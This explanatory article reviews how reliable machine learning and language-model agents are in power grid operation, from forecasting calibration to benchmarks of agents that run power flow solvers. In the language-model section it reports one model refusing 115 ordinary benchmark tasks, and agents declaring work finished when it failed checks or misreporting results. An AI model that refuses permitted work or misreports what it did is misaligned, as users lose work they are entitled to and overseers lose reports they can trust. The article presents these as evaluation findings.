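The weather forecasts that feed into demand forecasts have calibration problems too. Asch and colleagues tested three leading AI-based weather models, which run many simulations to produce a range of possible temperatures and rainfall. The ranges were mostly too narrow, and their coverage (how often the actual value fell inside the range) was worse in extreme conditions. Adaptive correction brought overall coverage within one percentage point of the target within days. It only partly corrected coverage of extreme temperatures and made little difference for extreme rainfall. The correction's mathematical guarantee doesn't apply to extremes considered on their own.

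### Ensembles and models that decline to answer

Averaging several models can reduce overconfidence, because the average falls when they disagree. If five networks give probabilities of 99, 99, 95, 70 and 62 percent that an outage is safe, the average is 85 percent, which is a better warning than the 99 percent an operator might have seen from one network. But averaging doesn't help with errors that all five share. Similarly, Asch and colleagues point out that even an unlimited number of weather simulations wouldn't give the right range, because the model differs from the real atmosphere.

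A model can also abstain, or decline to answer, when its confidence is below a threshold. Guo and colleagues give the example of passing uncertain diagnoses to a doctor. For the grid, *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures* describes a design by Marot and colleagues in which an assistant alerts operators in advance when its confidence in an action is low, so that they don't have to take over suddenly. Like a warning about unfamiliar inputs, abstention needs a fallback, so it suits screening better than demand forecasting, where a wide interval is more useful than no answer.

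The threshold is only as reliable as the model's calibration. If a utility accepted every alarm with at least 90 percent confidence, it would accept all 100 from the earlier example, and 20 of them would be false instead of five.

Conformal prediction can set a threshold without relying on the model's stated confidence. Suppose a screening model gives each outage a danger score. Engineers take 99 known dangerous outages that weren't in the training data and find the lowest score among them. The model then clears only outages that score below this and sends the rest to the full calculation. If a new dangerous outage is exchangeable with those 99, it has a 1 percent chance of scoring lowest of the 100, so the model should wrongly clear no more than about one dangerous outage in 100.

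The engineers have to calibrate on dangerous outages only. If they calibrated on all outages and just 1 percent were dangerous, a model could reach 99 percent coverage by labeling every outage safe. Angelopoulos and Bates recommend the same separation for a medical classifier that distinguishes cancer from normal cases.

If even one of the 99 dangerous outages has a very low score, this threshold lets the model clear hardly any outages, and the utility loses most of the speed it wanted. The 1 percent figure also stops applying if rebuilding the network gives dangerous outages lower scores than before. Engineers would then have to collect new examples and set the threshold again.

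## Are simpler models and physics-based tools more reliable?

Operators who reject a complex model need another method, such as a simpler statistical model like linear regression, or software that solves the equations describing the grid. These methods can also be wrong, so a fault in complex models is a reason to avoid them only if the alternative fails less often, or in ways that are easier to notice and correct.

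### When a learned pattern doesn't carry over

A flexible model can predict worse than a simple one in a new environment, such as another hospital, city or year, even though it can learn any straight-line relationship, plus curves, thresholds and combinations of inputs. *Why Linear Models Can Still Work in a Complex and Changing World* (Lin, Hou and colleagues, 2026) shows how this can happen.

Suppose the four forecasts in the SHAP example were a city's actual demand: 1,900 megawatts on mild weekend evenings, 2,100 on mild weekdays, 2,500 on hot weekends and 3,100 on hot weekdays. The best formula that adds one effect for heat and another for weekdays gives 1,800, 2,200, 2,600 and 3,000. It is off by 100 megawatts in every case because it can't represent heat raising demand more on weekdays than on weekends. A flexible model learns this difference too and makes no errors.

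Both models are then applied to a second city, where the leftover pattern has the same shape but may be smaller. The table's last column shows the flexible model's squared error minus the simple formula's, in units of 100 × 100. In these units, the first city's leftover pattern has a squared size of 1.

| Leftover pattern in the second city | Simple formula's error | Flexible model's error | Difference in squared error |
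| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100 MW | 100 MW | 0 MW | −1.0 |
| 80 MW | 80 MW | 20 MW | −0.6 |
| 50 MW | 50 MW | 50 MW | 0 |
| 30 MW | 30 MW | 70 MW | +0.4 |
| 0 MW | 0 MW | 100 MW | +1.0 |

The flexible model does worse once less than half of the pattern carries over. Lin and colleagues prove this more generally as their Proposition 1. Call the leftover pattern g_s in the old environment and g_t in the new one. The simple model misses all of g_t, and the flexible model misses g_t − g_s. Squaring both errors, averaging them and subtracting one from the other leaves

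extra error of the flexible model = ‖g_s‖² − 2⟨g_s, g_t⟩

Here ‖g_s‖² is the average square of the old pattern, ⟨g_s, g_t⟩ is the average product of the two patterns, and the overlap A is ⟨g_s, g_t⟩ / ‖g_s‖². When ‖g_s‖² = 1, the extra error is 1 − 2A, so an overlap of 0.3 adds 0.4 to the error and an overlap of 0.8 reduces it by 0.6.

With limited data, both models also make estimation errors, and the flexible model's are usually larger. If they are larger by 0.4 on the same scale, the extra error becomes 1.4 − 2A, and the flexible model is worth using only if more than 70 percent of the pattern carries over. This also assumes that the estimation errors are uncorrelated with the patterns, which Lin and colleagues call a strong assumption.

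### Where the argument fails

Proposition 1 assumes that every kind of input is as common in the new environment as in the old one. It also assumes that the same linear formulas are available in both, that the linear part of the relationship stays the same, and that random errors average zero for any given input.

Real changes on the grid often break these assumptions. A heatwave makes high temperatures more common. A lockdown lowers demand almost every evening, so even a straight-line formula fitted beforehand becomes inaccurate. In the pneumonia project, even logistic regression learned the misleading asthma pattern, because it could express that pattern with a single weight. A simple model is safer only if the unreliable patterns in the data are the ones it can't represent.

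Some nonlinear relationships hold everywhere. The laws behind power flow are the same in Texas and France, so a model doesn't become more robust by ignoring their nonlinearity. Proposition 1 is also about average squared error, so it doesn't cover rare, severe failures or tasks where one kind of mistake is much worse than another. Both matter when screening for outages. The proposition explains how a simple model can outperform a complex one, but we need tests to find out how often that happens.

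### Tests in medicine

Christodoulou, Ma and colleagues (2019), in *A systematic review shows no performance benefit of machine learning*, collected 282 comparisons from medical research between logistic regression, a simple model, and machine learning methods. They checked each for signs of bias, such as tuning a model on the patients used to test it. In the 145 comparisons with a low risk of bias, the two did equally well on average. In the other 137, machine learning was ahead by about as much as a rise in AUC from 0.80 to 0.85. Much of machine learning's reported advantage therefore probably came from poor testing.

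Half of the 71 studies in the review had no more than 1,250 patients, and the review excluded images, where neural networks are strongest. Only seven studies tested models on data from a later period or an outside source, so the review can't show which kind of model works better in a new setting.

*Peripheral endocrine–nutritional machine learning signature predicts short-term response to neoadjuvant immunochemotherapy*, which did use outside data, compared ten algorithms in 738 patients with stomach cancer. Logistic regression performed best on the outside data, with an AUC of 0.830. The tree ensembles were only 0.02 to 0.05 behind, which is within logistic regression's margin of error. Their AUC fell by 0.18 to 0.20 between the training data and the outside data, but a tree ensemble can almost memorise its training data, so its AUC there is a poor baseline for measuring the drop.

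Results differ among reviews of particular medical conditions. *Accuracy of Machine Learning Models for Early Prediction of Major Cardiovascular Events* found that complex models performed very well on training data but scored 0.76 on validation data, against 0.80 for logistic regression. *Comparing the Performance of Machine Learning Models and Conventional Risk Scores* reported 0.88 for machine learning and 0.79 for conventional scores in predicting death after a heart procedure. But its machine learning group included a form of logistic regression, so this is partly a comparison of new models with old scoring systems. In a review of stroke treatment, *Systematic evaluation of predictive models for futile recanalization before thrombectomy*, the averages were similar, at 0.83 for regression and 0.81 for machine learning, but the machine learning models varied more, from 0.65 to 0.98, compared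 with 0.78 to 0.87 for regression.

*The Ceiling Is in the Channel* (2026) reports typical AUCs of 0.78 to 0.80 for logistic regression and 0.83 to 0.87 for boosted trees. According to the paper, these figures can't isolate the model's effect, because the diseases, patients and test methods also differ between studies.

Newer models have narrowed the gap in calibration. Ebrahim (2026), in *Tabular foundation models are not a shortcut to calibrated clinical risk prediction*, tested three large neural networks pretrained on simulated data tables, which can predict risks from a hospital's records without further training. Ebrahim simulated patients so that the true risks were known, and compared the networks with a version of logistic regression designed for rare outcomes. In the 48 main scenarios, TabPFN-3.5's predictions were about as close to the true risks as logistic regression's in 44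 and closer in four. TabICLv2's predictions were further from the true risks than logistic regression's in four. Across 1,000 randomly drawn scenarios, the networks were clearly better in 25 to 38 percent and clearly worse in none.

An additive model, from the same family as the readable pneumonia model, did worst when trained on only 200 patients. On real data, every model, simple or complex, performed worse when the outcome became more or less common. Recalibrating on 500 local patients largely fixed the problem.

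### Gaps in the training data

Proposition 1 keeps the inputs the same and changes the relationship. In *Rethinking GA2Ms*, Dimitriadis, Machlanski and colleagues (2026) instead tested models on inputs from a region they had not seen in training, with the relationship unchanged. They cut a region out of each dataset, trained a tree ensemble and an additive model made of smooth curves on the rest, and compared the two inside the missing region.

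The additive model lost less accuracy than the tree ensemble on 18 of 22 datasets. On concrete strength, its R² (the share of variation a model accounts for) fell by 0.19, while the tree ensemble's fell by 0.46. This is probably because a smooth curve continues across a gap in the data, whereas a tree ensemble makes flat steps. The average advantage was 0.25, but more than half of that came from two datasets, and the median was about 0.12. Dimitriadis and colleagues also left out 13 datasets on which both models failed completely in the missing region, so smoothness helps but often isn't enough.

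A model that is less accurate on familiar data isn't necessarily more robust. In *Empirical Evaluation of Out-Of-Distribution Performance of Tabular Foundation Models*, Loza, Chushig-Muzo and colleagues (2026) tested nine pretrained networks on three real datasets with a known shift, such as voters from another region. The networks were generally less accurate on the unfamiliar data, but those that were more accurate on familiar data also tended to be more accurate on the unfamiliar data. The test included no simple models, so it doesn't show whether one would have lost less accuracy.

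### Simple and complex load forecasts

MISO, which runs the grid across much of the central United States, uses linear regression for its five-minute demand forecast and neural networks for forecasts up to seven days ahead. This is a sensible division. If the last three demand readings were 60,000, 60,150 and 60,300 megawatts, a straight line gives 60,450 for the next, and a neural network could hardly improve on that. Demand next Thursday depends on the weather, the calendar and how they combine, so a flexible model has more to learn.

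PJM's experiments show that complex models can improve a load forecast but can also go wrong. *Hourly Electricity Load Forecasting Using Machine Learning Algorithms* (Wu, Walter and Giacomoni, 2024) compares a tree ensemble called XGBoost with an ordinary neural network, an LSTM and a transformer. XGBoost was slightly more accurate than the other three and much faster. In two comparisons for the whole PJM grid, its typical error was 1,523 megawatts against 1,909 for the existing forecast, and 1,267 against 1,835.

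The XGBoost model improved the forecast in every large zone except Dominion's, in Virginia. Data centres there used an average of 2.7 gigawatts in 2022 and 3.2 in 2023, and Dominion's demand kept growing while demand across PJM drifted down. The model was trained on seven years of data in which Dominion's demand was mostly lower. Wu and colleagues added a second, deliberately weak model that predicts the first one's error from the size of the forecast and the hour of the day. With this correction, Dominion's forecast beat the existing one in all four comparisons, and the other zones' forecasts hardly changed. The correction was small, but someone first had to notice the fault and work out its cause.

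PJM combines its models' forecasts with its operators' judgement, which can account for things the models have no input for. Walter, Cabezas and colleagues (2024), in *Insights from PJM Interconnection's Exploration of Artificial Intelligence*, give the example of spring 2020, when weekday peaks fell by an average of 10.4 percent and past patterns no longer held. They add that a model often gets worse so gradually that staff find it hard to tell when to switch to a backup. But judgement doesn't guarantee an accurate forecast, as California's hand-adjusted forecasts showed in spring 2020.

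### When the trusted tools failed

Physics-based simulations use well-tested laws, but they also need data about thousands of generators, lines and loads. On 10 August 1996, the power flowing between the Pacific Northwest and California began to rise and fall about once every four seconds. The swings grew until the western grid broke apart, and about 7.5 million customers lost power. When engineers simulated the event with the region's standard models, the swings died away and the simulated grid stayed stable.

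Engineers at the Bonneville Power Administration, which runs much of the Northwest's transmission, later reproduced the recorded swings, but only after changing how the simulation represented turbine controls, a long direct-current line and customers' loads. The errors were in how these parts were modeled, not in the physical laws. Planners had used the faulty models to decide how much power the lines could safely carry, and the results showed no sign of the errors.

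The failures on 14 August 2003 were in software and in how people used it. The joint US-Canadian task force that investigated the blackout found that MISO's state estimator stopped giving usable results shortly after noon because it lacked the current status of a line that had just failed. An analyst fixed the problem but forgot to turn the automatic runs back on. After staff discovered this, a second missing line status delayed them further. The estimator was fully working again at 16:04, about two minutes before the cascade became almost unstoppable.

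Meanwhile, the alarm software at FirstEnergy, the Ohio utility whose lines were touching trees, had failed at 14:14. The utility's operators didn't realise this for more than an hour. They took the lack of alarms to mean that nothing was wrong, and didn't believe callers who told them otherwise.

In Texas, a fault at a conventional power station near Odessa in May 2021 caused solar plants, some of them far away, to cut their output by about 1,100 megawatts. A similar fault in June 2022 removed about 2,500 megawatts from the grid, including about 1,700 from solar plants. These plants connect to the grid through inverters, electronic devices whose software controls how they respond to a disturbance. NERC's inquiries found that planners' models of many of the plants didn't match how the equipment behaved, so studies done before the plants were connected had not predicted the losses.

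The Iberian blackout of April 2025 exposed a weakness in planning and rules. According to the Spanish government's inquiry, the system operator had scheduled ten conventional power stations to help control the voltage that day, the fewest so far that year. One dropped out the evening before, and the operator decided it didn't need a replacement for the middle of the day. Several of the others then absorbed less excess voltage than the rules required. Most wind and solar plants couldn't help, because under the rules at the time they had to follow a fixed setting instead of responding to the voltage.

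A tool can also work as designed and still be inadequate. Walter and colleagues describe a violent windstorm in 2022, when PJM ordered a utility to disconnect customers before a further failure could start a cascade. PJM's tools and procedures assume one possible failure and one overloaded line at a time. That day, 16 lines or other pieces of transmission equipment were out of service, and operators had to guard against ten possible failures and respect several limits at once. A proposed replacement combines optimisation with machine learning to choose which customers to disconnect, but PJM's staff concluded that an operator would still have to check its plan.

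### Solvers and shortcuts

Even with perfect data, the calculation may fail. The power that a line can carry between two places is roughly

P = (V₁V₂ / X) × sin δ

where V₁ and V₂ are the voltages at its ends, X is the line's resistance to alternating current and δ is the angle between the two voltages. The sine can't exceed 1. If V₁V₂/X is 200 megawatts and the load needs 210, the equation has no solution, and a solver will adjust its guess over and over until it reaches its time limit. But a solver can also fail to converge when a solution exists, because it started from a poor guess. The engineer then has to find out whether the grid is in danger or only the calculation went astray.

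Optimal power flow also requires finding the cheapest answer. A typical solver starts from a guess, moves in small steps towards lower cost and stops when every small step would raise it. With the full alternating-current equations, there can be several such stopping points, and the solver may stop at one that is safe but costs more than necessary.

Many electricity markets avoid both problems by using the DC approximation, which treats voltage as constant and replaces the curved equations with straight lines. A solver can then always find the cheapest answer, but to a slightly different problem. Pineda and colleagues report that such answers never satisfy the full equations exactly. They adjusted the answers from several methods until they did, then measured how much more they cost than the answer from a full solver:

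| Grid | DC approximation | Neural network | Pineda and colleagues' readable method |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 14 buses | 6.5% | 0.56% | 0.02% |
| 30 buses | 3.5% | 1.6% | 0.24% |
| 57 buses | 0.24% | 0.51% | 0.07% |
| 118 buses | 7.0% | 4.8% | 2.2% |

The neural network beat the trusted approximation on three of the four grids, but Pineda and colleagues had trained each network 100 times and kept the most accurate version. The networks became much less accurate when they cut the training data from 8,000 cases to 2,000, while the accuracy of their own method hardly changed. That method uses machine learning only to choose a starting point and the power flow equations for the rest, and it came first on every grid.

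### Searching with a simulator

Grid control offers a more direct test of whether learning is necessary. In *A Rollout-Based Approach to Real-Time Topology and Dispatch Control*, Krame Kadurha, van der Burg and colleagues (2026) describe a controller that they entered in a competition on a simulated grid of 118 buses, built with Grid2Op. It has no learned decision rule. When lines become heavily loaded, it does the following:

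1. It lists possible actions, using quick approximations to pick out promising ones. They include regrouping the equipment in a substation, opening a line, and changing what generators and batteries do.
2. It simulates each action over the next ten minutes with the full power flow equations.
3. It scores the results by overloads, wasted renewable energy and cost, then looks for actions in other regions that improve the score further.
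4. It applies the best combination, or does nothing if no action helps.

The controller kept the grid running for the whole week in 189 of 208 final test scenarios, even though the competition repeatedly disconnected lines without warning. In the researchers' own runs, it completed 706 of 764 weeks, compared with 152 when no action was taken. It made 99 percent of its decisions in less than 0.77 seconds, so a grid of this size didn't require the speed of a neural network.

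The researchers had tried adding machine-learned components. A model that suggested extra actions gave no detectable improvement, and the best model for ranking actions only matched their hand-written score. A model that chose actions directly performed worse after training than before. The researchers say these results apply to the models they tried, not to machine learning in general.

Part of the controller's success came from a quirk of the competition, which cancelled an attack on a region if one of the lines it could target there was already out of service. The controller deliberately kept one such line open in each region. In the 764 runs, it faced 62 attacks, compared with 2,378 when the researchers turned this trick off. It still completed 679 weeks without the trick, so most of its performance did not depend on it.

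A bigger caveat is that the test grid was simulated. The controller's predictions used the same kind of power flow calculation as the simulated grid, and the main thing they left out was surprise attacks. On a real grid, the predictions would also reflect any errors in the line ratings and generator models, as the simulations did in 1996.

### Is there a double standard?

Supporters of machine learning could reasonably complain that operators hold it to a higher standard than existing tools. Before 1996, utilities relied every day on models of the western grid that nobody had proved accurate. If a neural network had wrongly predicted a stable grid that afternoon, critics would probably still be citing the error. Operators also accept an alarm system that can fail silently and an approximation that misses the true cost by several percent, but they expect new models to come with explanations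 and guarantees.

The usual argument for physics-based tools is that they extrapolate to new conditions. To study a line outage that has never happened, an engineer deletes the line from the data, and the same equations apply. A neural network may not handle such an outage, as Rivera and colleagues found with the one they trained only on the intact grid. Failures of physics-based tools are also easier to trace. The Bonneville engineers could examine turbines, loads and the direct-current line one at a time because the simulation modeled each separately. If a neural network had been wrong, they could have retrained it, but examining its weights one at a time would not have led them to the turbine controls.

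This reply is convincing for ordinary power flow, where engineers know the laws exactly and can measure most of the numbers. It is weaker for simulations of the seconds after a fault, which depend on how millions of appliances and thousands of inverters respond. Planners represent these devices with simplified models that may never have been compared with the real equipment. Engineers also understood the lesson of 1996 well, but inaccurate models still misled planners in Texas in 2021 and again in 2022.

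A neural network trained to replace such a simulation would reproduce its errors and add its own. One trained on the 1996 models, for example, would have predicted that the swings would die away. A model trained on measurements could do better, but only if the recordings include enough serious disturbances, which are rare.

Solver failures are also easier to notice than neural network failures. A solver that doesn't converge returns no answer, so the operator knows there is a problem, whereas a neural network returns a number for any input. But conventional tools can also fail without warning, as the 1996 models and FirstEnergy's alarms did.

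The charge of a double standard is fair for some tasks, most clearly load forecasting. No equation gives a city's demand, and the older statistical models also failed in the lockdowns, so operators should use whichever model has smaller errors on later data, including the worst days. For power flow, operators are right to hold a neural network to a stricter standard than the solver it imitates, because the solver can be used to check it and the network's only advantage is speed. For simulations of the seconds after a fault, both physics-based and machine-learning models should have to reproduce recordings of real disturbances before anyone relies on them.

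## Do language models raise the same concerns?

A load forecasting model takes a fixed list of inputs, such as the temperature and the day of the week, and returns a number. A language model, the kind of program behind chatbots like ChatGPT, takes any text and returns text, which can include working code. It can help with jobs that nobody has reduced to a formula, such as planning a study or checking an application against the rules. It is also harder to test, because nobody can list all the requests it might receive, and many of them have no single right answer.

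A language model may also give different answers to the same question. It writes a few characters at a time. At each step, it calculates a probability for each possible continuation and usually picks one at random according to those probabilities. A different pick near the start can lead to a different answer.

A language model that can run other programs is also a kind of agent. It runs a program, reads the result, chooses the next step and repeats this until the task seems finished. Al-Refai, Shahbaz and colleagues (2026) warn in *Engineering Trustworthy Agentic AI for Critical Systems* that errors can accumulate in such a loop. If each of 20 steps has a 99 percent chance of being right and nothing corrects the mistakes, all 20 will be right only about 82 percent of the time.

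### The model plans and the solver calculates

Grid researchers now commonly use a language model to work out which studies to run, write the commands and summarise the results, but leave the calculations to a conventional power flow solver.

In *An Agentic Framework for Automated Power System Studies and Grid Connection Assessment*, Huang, Kapoor and Louise (2026) tested Grid Studio, a system of this kind that they had developed, against several others. They used 519 tasks from eight sets of published tests, on networks of up to 9,241 buses. A system got full marks only if its answer was right and its records showed that it had run the right study on the right version of the network. A right answer without that evidence earned half marks.

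| System | Average score | Passed, of 109 tasks on networks above 2,000 buses |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Grid Studio | 99.9% | 108 |
| Power-Agent | 99.4% | 106 |
| Codex CLI, using GPT-6.1 sol | 99.4% | 90 |
| Claude Code | 85.4% | 74 |
| GPT-6.1 sol without tools | 40.8% | 0 |
| Fable 5.1 without tools | 28.3% | 0 |

GPT-6.1 sol scored 41 percent when it had to solve the network equations in text and 99 percent when it could write and run code. Power-Agent adds an established power flow program and written instructions to Claude Code, which raised the score from 85 to 99 percent. Fable 5.1's score is a poor measure of its arithmetic, because it refused 115 tasks and ran out of space on another 170.

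The tests took place in October and November 2026, and both named models already have successors. When a benchmark needed a study that Grid Studio's tools didn't cover, Huang and colleagues extended the tools and ran the benchmark again. Grid Studio's narrow lead over the other agents is therefore weak evidence that it is better, but the gap between agents and models without tools is far too large for these changes to explain.

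### One study, step by step

Picault and Goubet (2026), in *Orchestrating Power Grid Studies with Multi-Agent AI and MCP Servers*, describe pypowsybl-mcp, which connects language models to simulation software that the French operator RTE uses. (MCP, the Model Context Protocol, is a standard way of making such connections.) In one example, an engineer asks for an N-1 analysis of disconnecting line 171 on a 118-bus test grid, with a summary of any limits it would violate. In the workflow they propose, the study goes like this:

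1. A planning agent breaks the request into steps, and the engineer approves or corrects the plan.
2. A second agent loads the network. The software keeps it in memory, so that every later step uses the same grid.
3. The agent defines the loss of line 171 as a contingency and tells the solver to run the power flow without it.
4. The software filters the results, because a full list could be too long for the language model to handle. The agent can still request the details.
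5. The agent writes a summary for the engineer to check. It can also export the study as a script that runs without the language model.

Even this short request has two meanings. The engineer may only want to know what happens if line 171 fails. Or the line may be due for repairs, and the engineer wants to know whether the grid could then survive the loss of any one of the other 185 lines. The solver would answer either question correctly, so the engineer has to catch any misinterpretation by reading the plan.

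The agent has 34 tools, 16 of them for inspecting or changing the network. Picault and Goubet want to limit the tools by the user's job, so that staff who operate the grid can't alter its structure the way planners do. In preliminary tests, an agent completed an N-1 analysis on standard test grids and on RTE networks of realistic size. Picault and Goubet haven't yet measured how often it succeeds, and they say several problems must be solved before operational use.

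### Connecting a new power station

Before a power station or data centre can connect to the grid, engineers check its application against the rules and study how the connection would affect the network. Huang and colleagues tested language models on both tasks. On 45 questions about British grid regulation, their document system and Claude Code both gave only correct answers, but their system found and cited 97 percent of the right evidence, compared with 86 percent for Claude Code. An engineer has to check an answer by hand if it cites the wrong passage.

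If a project would overload lines, the grid needs reinforcement. For a 700-megawatt project on a 118-bus network, an agent working alone designed reinforcements costing an average of $395 million over two runs. When the agent could use an optimiser, the average was $166 million. Both designs removed every overload that the project caused, so the more expensive one would have passed a safety check despite costing $229 million more than necessary. In five such studies, the optimiser cut the cost by 33 to 67 percent.

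### Vague requests and large searches

Engineers often describe a situation without giving numbers. Shen, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *ProOPF*, tested whether language models could turn such descriptions into optimal power flow problems. In the simplest cases, the request stated each change, such as 10 percent more demand at one bus. In others it only described conditions such as a heatwave, which the model had to translate into, for example, lower line limits. Some cases also required a new kind of constraint, cost or decision. These are the shares each model got right in February 2026, after seeing some examples:

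| Request | GPT-5.2 | Claude 4.5 Sonnet | Gemini 3.0 Pro |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Stated changes | 33% | 78% | 94% |
| Stated changes and a new element | 10% | 38% | 31% |
| Described conditions | 7% | 7% | 7% |
| Described conditions and a new element | 0% | 0% | 0% |

On the hardest cases, extra guidance raised GPT-5.2's score to 27 percent and Claude 4.5 Sonnet's to 23 percent. GPT-5.2 also lost many marks to trivial coding errors, which an agent could fix by running its code. These models are several releases old, so the scores don't show what current models can do.

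But Huang and colleagues' near-perfect scores don't show that newer models have solved the problem. They used only 19 of the 121 ProOPF cases, and they filled in missing details in six of those and in 156 of the 352 tasks they took from another benchmark. Adding the details was fair for comparing systems, but it removed much of the guesswork a real request would involve.

An agent can also choose badly what to test. In *PowerAgentBench-SS* (Mylonas, Foti and colleagues, 2026), agents looked for the 20 most severe double outages among 1,035 on a 39-bus grid, but could test only 80. GPT-5.5 found 30 percent of the 20 on average. Testing the pairs of lines that carried the most power found 52 percent, and GPT-5.5 had a tool that would have ranked the pairs this way. GPT-5.5 did usually find an outage almost as severe as the worst one.

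A computer could easily test all 1,035 pairs, but a utility with 17,000 lines has about 144 million. Huang and colleagues' version of this benchmark covers only single outages, so it doesn't show whether newer models search better.

### The five concerns with a solver in place

**Interpretability** becomes less of a problem. Nobody can follow the language model's calculation, but an engineer can read the commands it wrote, and the solver's equations are well known. Reading the commands won't reveal a study that the agent should have run but didn't.

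The solver guarantees only that its answer satisfies the power flow equations for the case it received, which may be the wrong case. Suppose an operator asks whether line A could survive the loss of line B on the hot evening. If the agent loads the afternoon forecast instead of the latest state estimate, the solver gives 1,120 megawatts instead of 1,200, and the agent wrongly reports that A is safe.

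*PFAgent* (She, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that errors in code that language models write for power systems often come from confusing a program's built-in test networks with the user's own files.

Formal verification can't rule out such mistakes, because no formula defines the right study for every request. Test results are the main evidence. Grid Studio failed three of its 519 tasks, so its true failure rate on similar tasks could be as high as about 1.5 percent. None of the 519 tasks was a multi-stage study.

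The program that marks a test can also be wrong. *Power Systems Agent Benchmark* (Trashchenkov, 2026) describes a case in which three agents correctly located a fault in the same section of line, but the benchmark marked them wrong. The benchmark's reference solution contained the same error as its marking program, so the two had always agreed.

**Unfamiliar data** is less of a problem for the calculation, since the equations still apply to an outage that nobody has studied before, but the language model can struggle with unfamiliar software. She and colleagues asked a general-purpose model to write code for a power flow program called ANDES, and it passed none of 100 test scenarios. It passed all 100 when given relevant pages from the manual, example code and other built-in guidance.

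*PS-HalluBench* (2026) found that GPT-5.4 correctly answered 28 of 40 questions about the layout of standard test grids from memory, and 39 when it had verified network data.

**Fragility** remains a concern in the agent's planning. An exported script should give the same numbers each time, but asking the agent again may produce a different script. Results also depend on the software around the model. In Trashchenkov's tests, the model GLM-4.6 scored 0.78 out of 1 with one agent program and 0.44 with another, although he ran each combination only once. EPRI, a research institute for the power industry, runs several trials of each model in its benchmark of power-sector questions.

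An agent may show a new form of **overconfidence** by reporting that it has finished when the work is wrong. *PS-HalluBench* also reports that a language model may accept a false assumption in a question or fail to recognise that it has too little evidence.

*Done Is Not Correct* (2026) measured the problem in computer-aided design. In 22 of 156 attempts, agents reported finishing an object that looked valid but failed at least one check. When they had to measure the object first, this happened only five times. According to *LLMs and Agentic AI Systems for Smart Grids* (2026), most earlier grid systems relied on the solver's output without separately checking the final result.

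An agent that uses a solver can also misreport the result. The errors Trashchenkov found in cheaper models included a fault current a thousand times too small, as would result from confusing amperes with kiloamperes, and the opposite of the correct answer on whether equipment could stay connected through a fault.

Utilities may still prefer smaller models, which can run on a utility's own computers, because operating data is often confidential (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2026, *PowerBench*). The four cheaper models scored between 0.66 and 0.93 with the better of the two agent programs, compared with 0.97 for Codex with GPT-5.5.

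### Reconstructing what an agent did

If a utility saves a forecasting model and its inputs, an investigator can run the forecast again. An agent's work may not be repeatable, because the language model may take different steps the second time or its supplier may have withdrawn the old version. The utility therefore has to record what the agent does as it happens. Most utilities can't do this, according to the expert whom Wilden interviewed.

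*Human-Supervised Artificial Intelligence Researchers in Electric Power Systems* (2026) lists what a simulation record should include: the input data and network cases, the units, the version of each tool, any random seeds, and a link between each instruction and the command the software actually ran. The agent developed by She and colleagues keeps a log that connects every result to a particular script and solver run.

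Changes to an agent's memory need to be recorded as well. The Grid Agents system and the agent built by She and colleagues can both add lessons from earlier work to their instructions, so an agent's behaviour may change from one day to the next even if the language model hasn't changed. In the Grid Agents system, a person has to approve any change that would affect other users. Al-Refai and colleagues recommend documenting such updates and protecting logs against tampering. They also warn that an agent's explanation may be only a rationalisation of what it did, so an investigator should give more weight to the logged commands.

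### Who uses them?

System operators have made more progress with AI in offices and planning departments than in control rooms. Canary Media's *These AI tools could help get clean power onto the grid faster* reports that PJM and the utility Duke Energy use AI to speed up parts of the connection process. Walton's *Machine Learning Curves* (2026) reports that ERCOT is working with MIT on machine learning for connection planning. These projects don't necessarily use language models. Trashchenkov wrote in June 2026 that work on language model agents for power systems was almost entirely experimental.

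*AI Is Usually Cast as a Grid Burden* (Larson, 2026) reports that the US Department of Energy is also funding AI tools to support operators in real time, but that doesn't mean any control room uses them. Contingency analysis already runs automatically every few minutes, so an agent would be most useful when an operator has an unusual question.

Grid Studio's median time per task was about 14 seconds, not counting start-up, so speed may not be the main obstacle. Checking the work takes longer. A planner can spend an afternoon checking whether an agent used the right case, but an operator with an overloaded line may have only 15 minutes to check the answer and act on it.

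## What checks make a model safe enough to use?

A dispatcher with 15 minutes to relieve an overloaded line doesn't have time to investigate a model, so the utility has to do most of the checking beforehand and automate much of the rest. One way to check a model is to expand its role in stages. Engineers first test it on past data and then in a simulator. Next they run it in shadow mode, where it receives live data but nobody acts on its output. After that, operators can use its recommendations, and eventually it might carry out a few actions itself.

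Suppose a utility has trained a neural network to relieve congestion, the overloading of lines. When contingency analysis shows that losing line B would overload line A, the network recommends which breakers to open or close.

### Before anyone sees a recommendation

The first stage uses congested hours from the utility's records. Engineers calculate the power flow that would follow from each of the network's recommendations and compare it with the result of what the operators did. They shouldn't score the network by how often it agrees with past operators, because a different action may be better than theirs. Holding back a whole year and several grid layouts from training also tests how the network handles unfamiliar data, and training it several times tests its fragility.

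The project should stop here if the network relieves fewer overloads than the operators' usual remedies, or if it does much worse on the layouts it wasn't trained on. *Test And Validation Framework For Grid Data Analytics* (2026), which concerns congestion forecasts, warns that testing a machine learning model once on a limited set of inputs isn't enough.

Test data can also become a less reliable check when developers keep using it to make design choices. Krame Kadurha and colleagues used 33 evaluations of 14 versions of their competition controller, all on the same 208 simulated weeks, to decide which features to keep. On a final set they hadn't seen, the controller completed slightly more weeks, 189 instead of 184. But its overall score, which also reflects costs and wasted renewable energy, fell from 72.9 to 64.4, and they don't yet know why.

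Past cases are snapshots, so they don't show what happens after the neural network acts. In a simulator, each action changes the grid, and engineers can follow a week of decisions while adding outages and rare emergencies. *Robustness of Reinforcement Learning-Based Congestion Management in Low-Voltage Grids* (2026) describes a test that also adds noise to the measurements and errors to the model of the grid. If the neural network's actions ever black out a simulated grid that would have stayed on without them, the engineers should find out why before going further.

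Testing a model in a simulator won't show where the simulator itself is wrong. On a real grid, reconnecting a line that is out of service usually helps. In simulations that Krame Kadurha and colleagues ran, a controller that only reconnected lines completed 92 of 764 weeks, while one that did nothing completed 152. Reconnecting lines led to more attacks because of a quirk in how the competition treated lines already out of service. A neural network trained under such rules could learn a habit that would be harmful elsewhere.

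Shadow mode exposes the model to the control room's real data, including late and missing readings. It can also reveal faults in how the software fits together. Krame Kadurha and colleagues' controller estimated how each action would change the line flows, using factors that depend on the grid's layout. In their own runs, it recalculated these factors for the current layout at every step. On the competition's platform, it kept using the factors for the original layout because it read them from a part of the software that the platform never updated.

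Suppose the network makes four recommendations a week in shadow mode. Six months would produce about 104, and if none were harmful, the rule of three would put the rate of harmful ones below about 3 percent. The engineers should go back a stage if far more recommendations fail a power flow check than in the simulator, say 20 percent instead of 5. Even with a clean record, they wouldn't know what the recommended actions would really have done or how people respond to the advice, because operators are still making their own decisions.

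### Checking each action at run time

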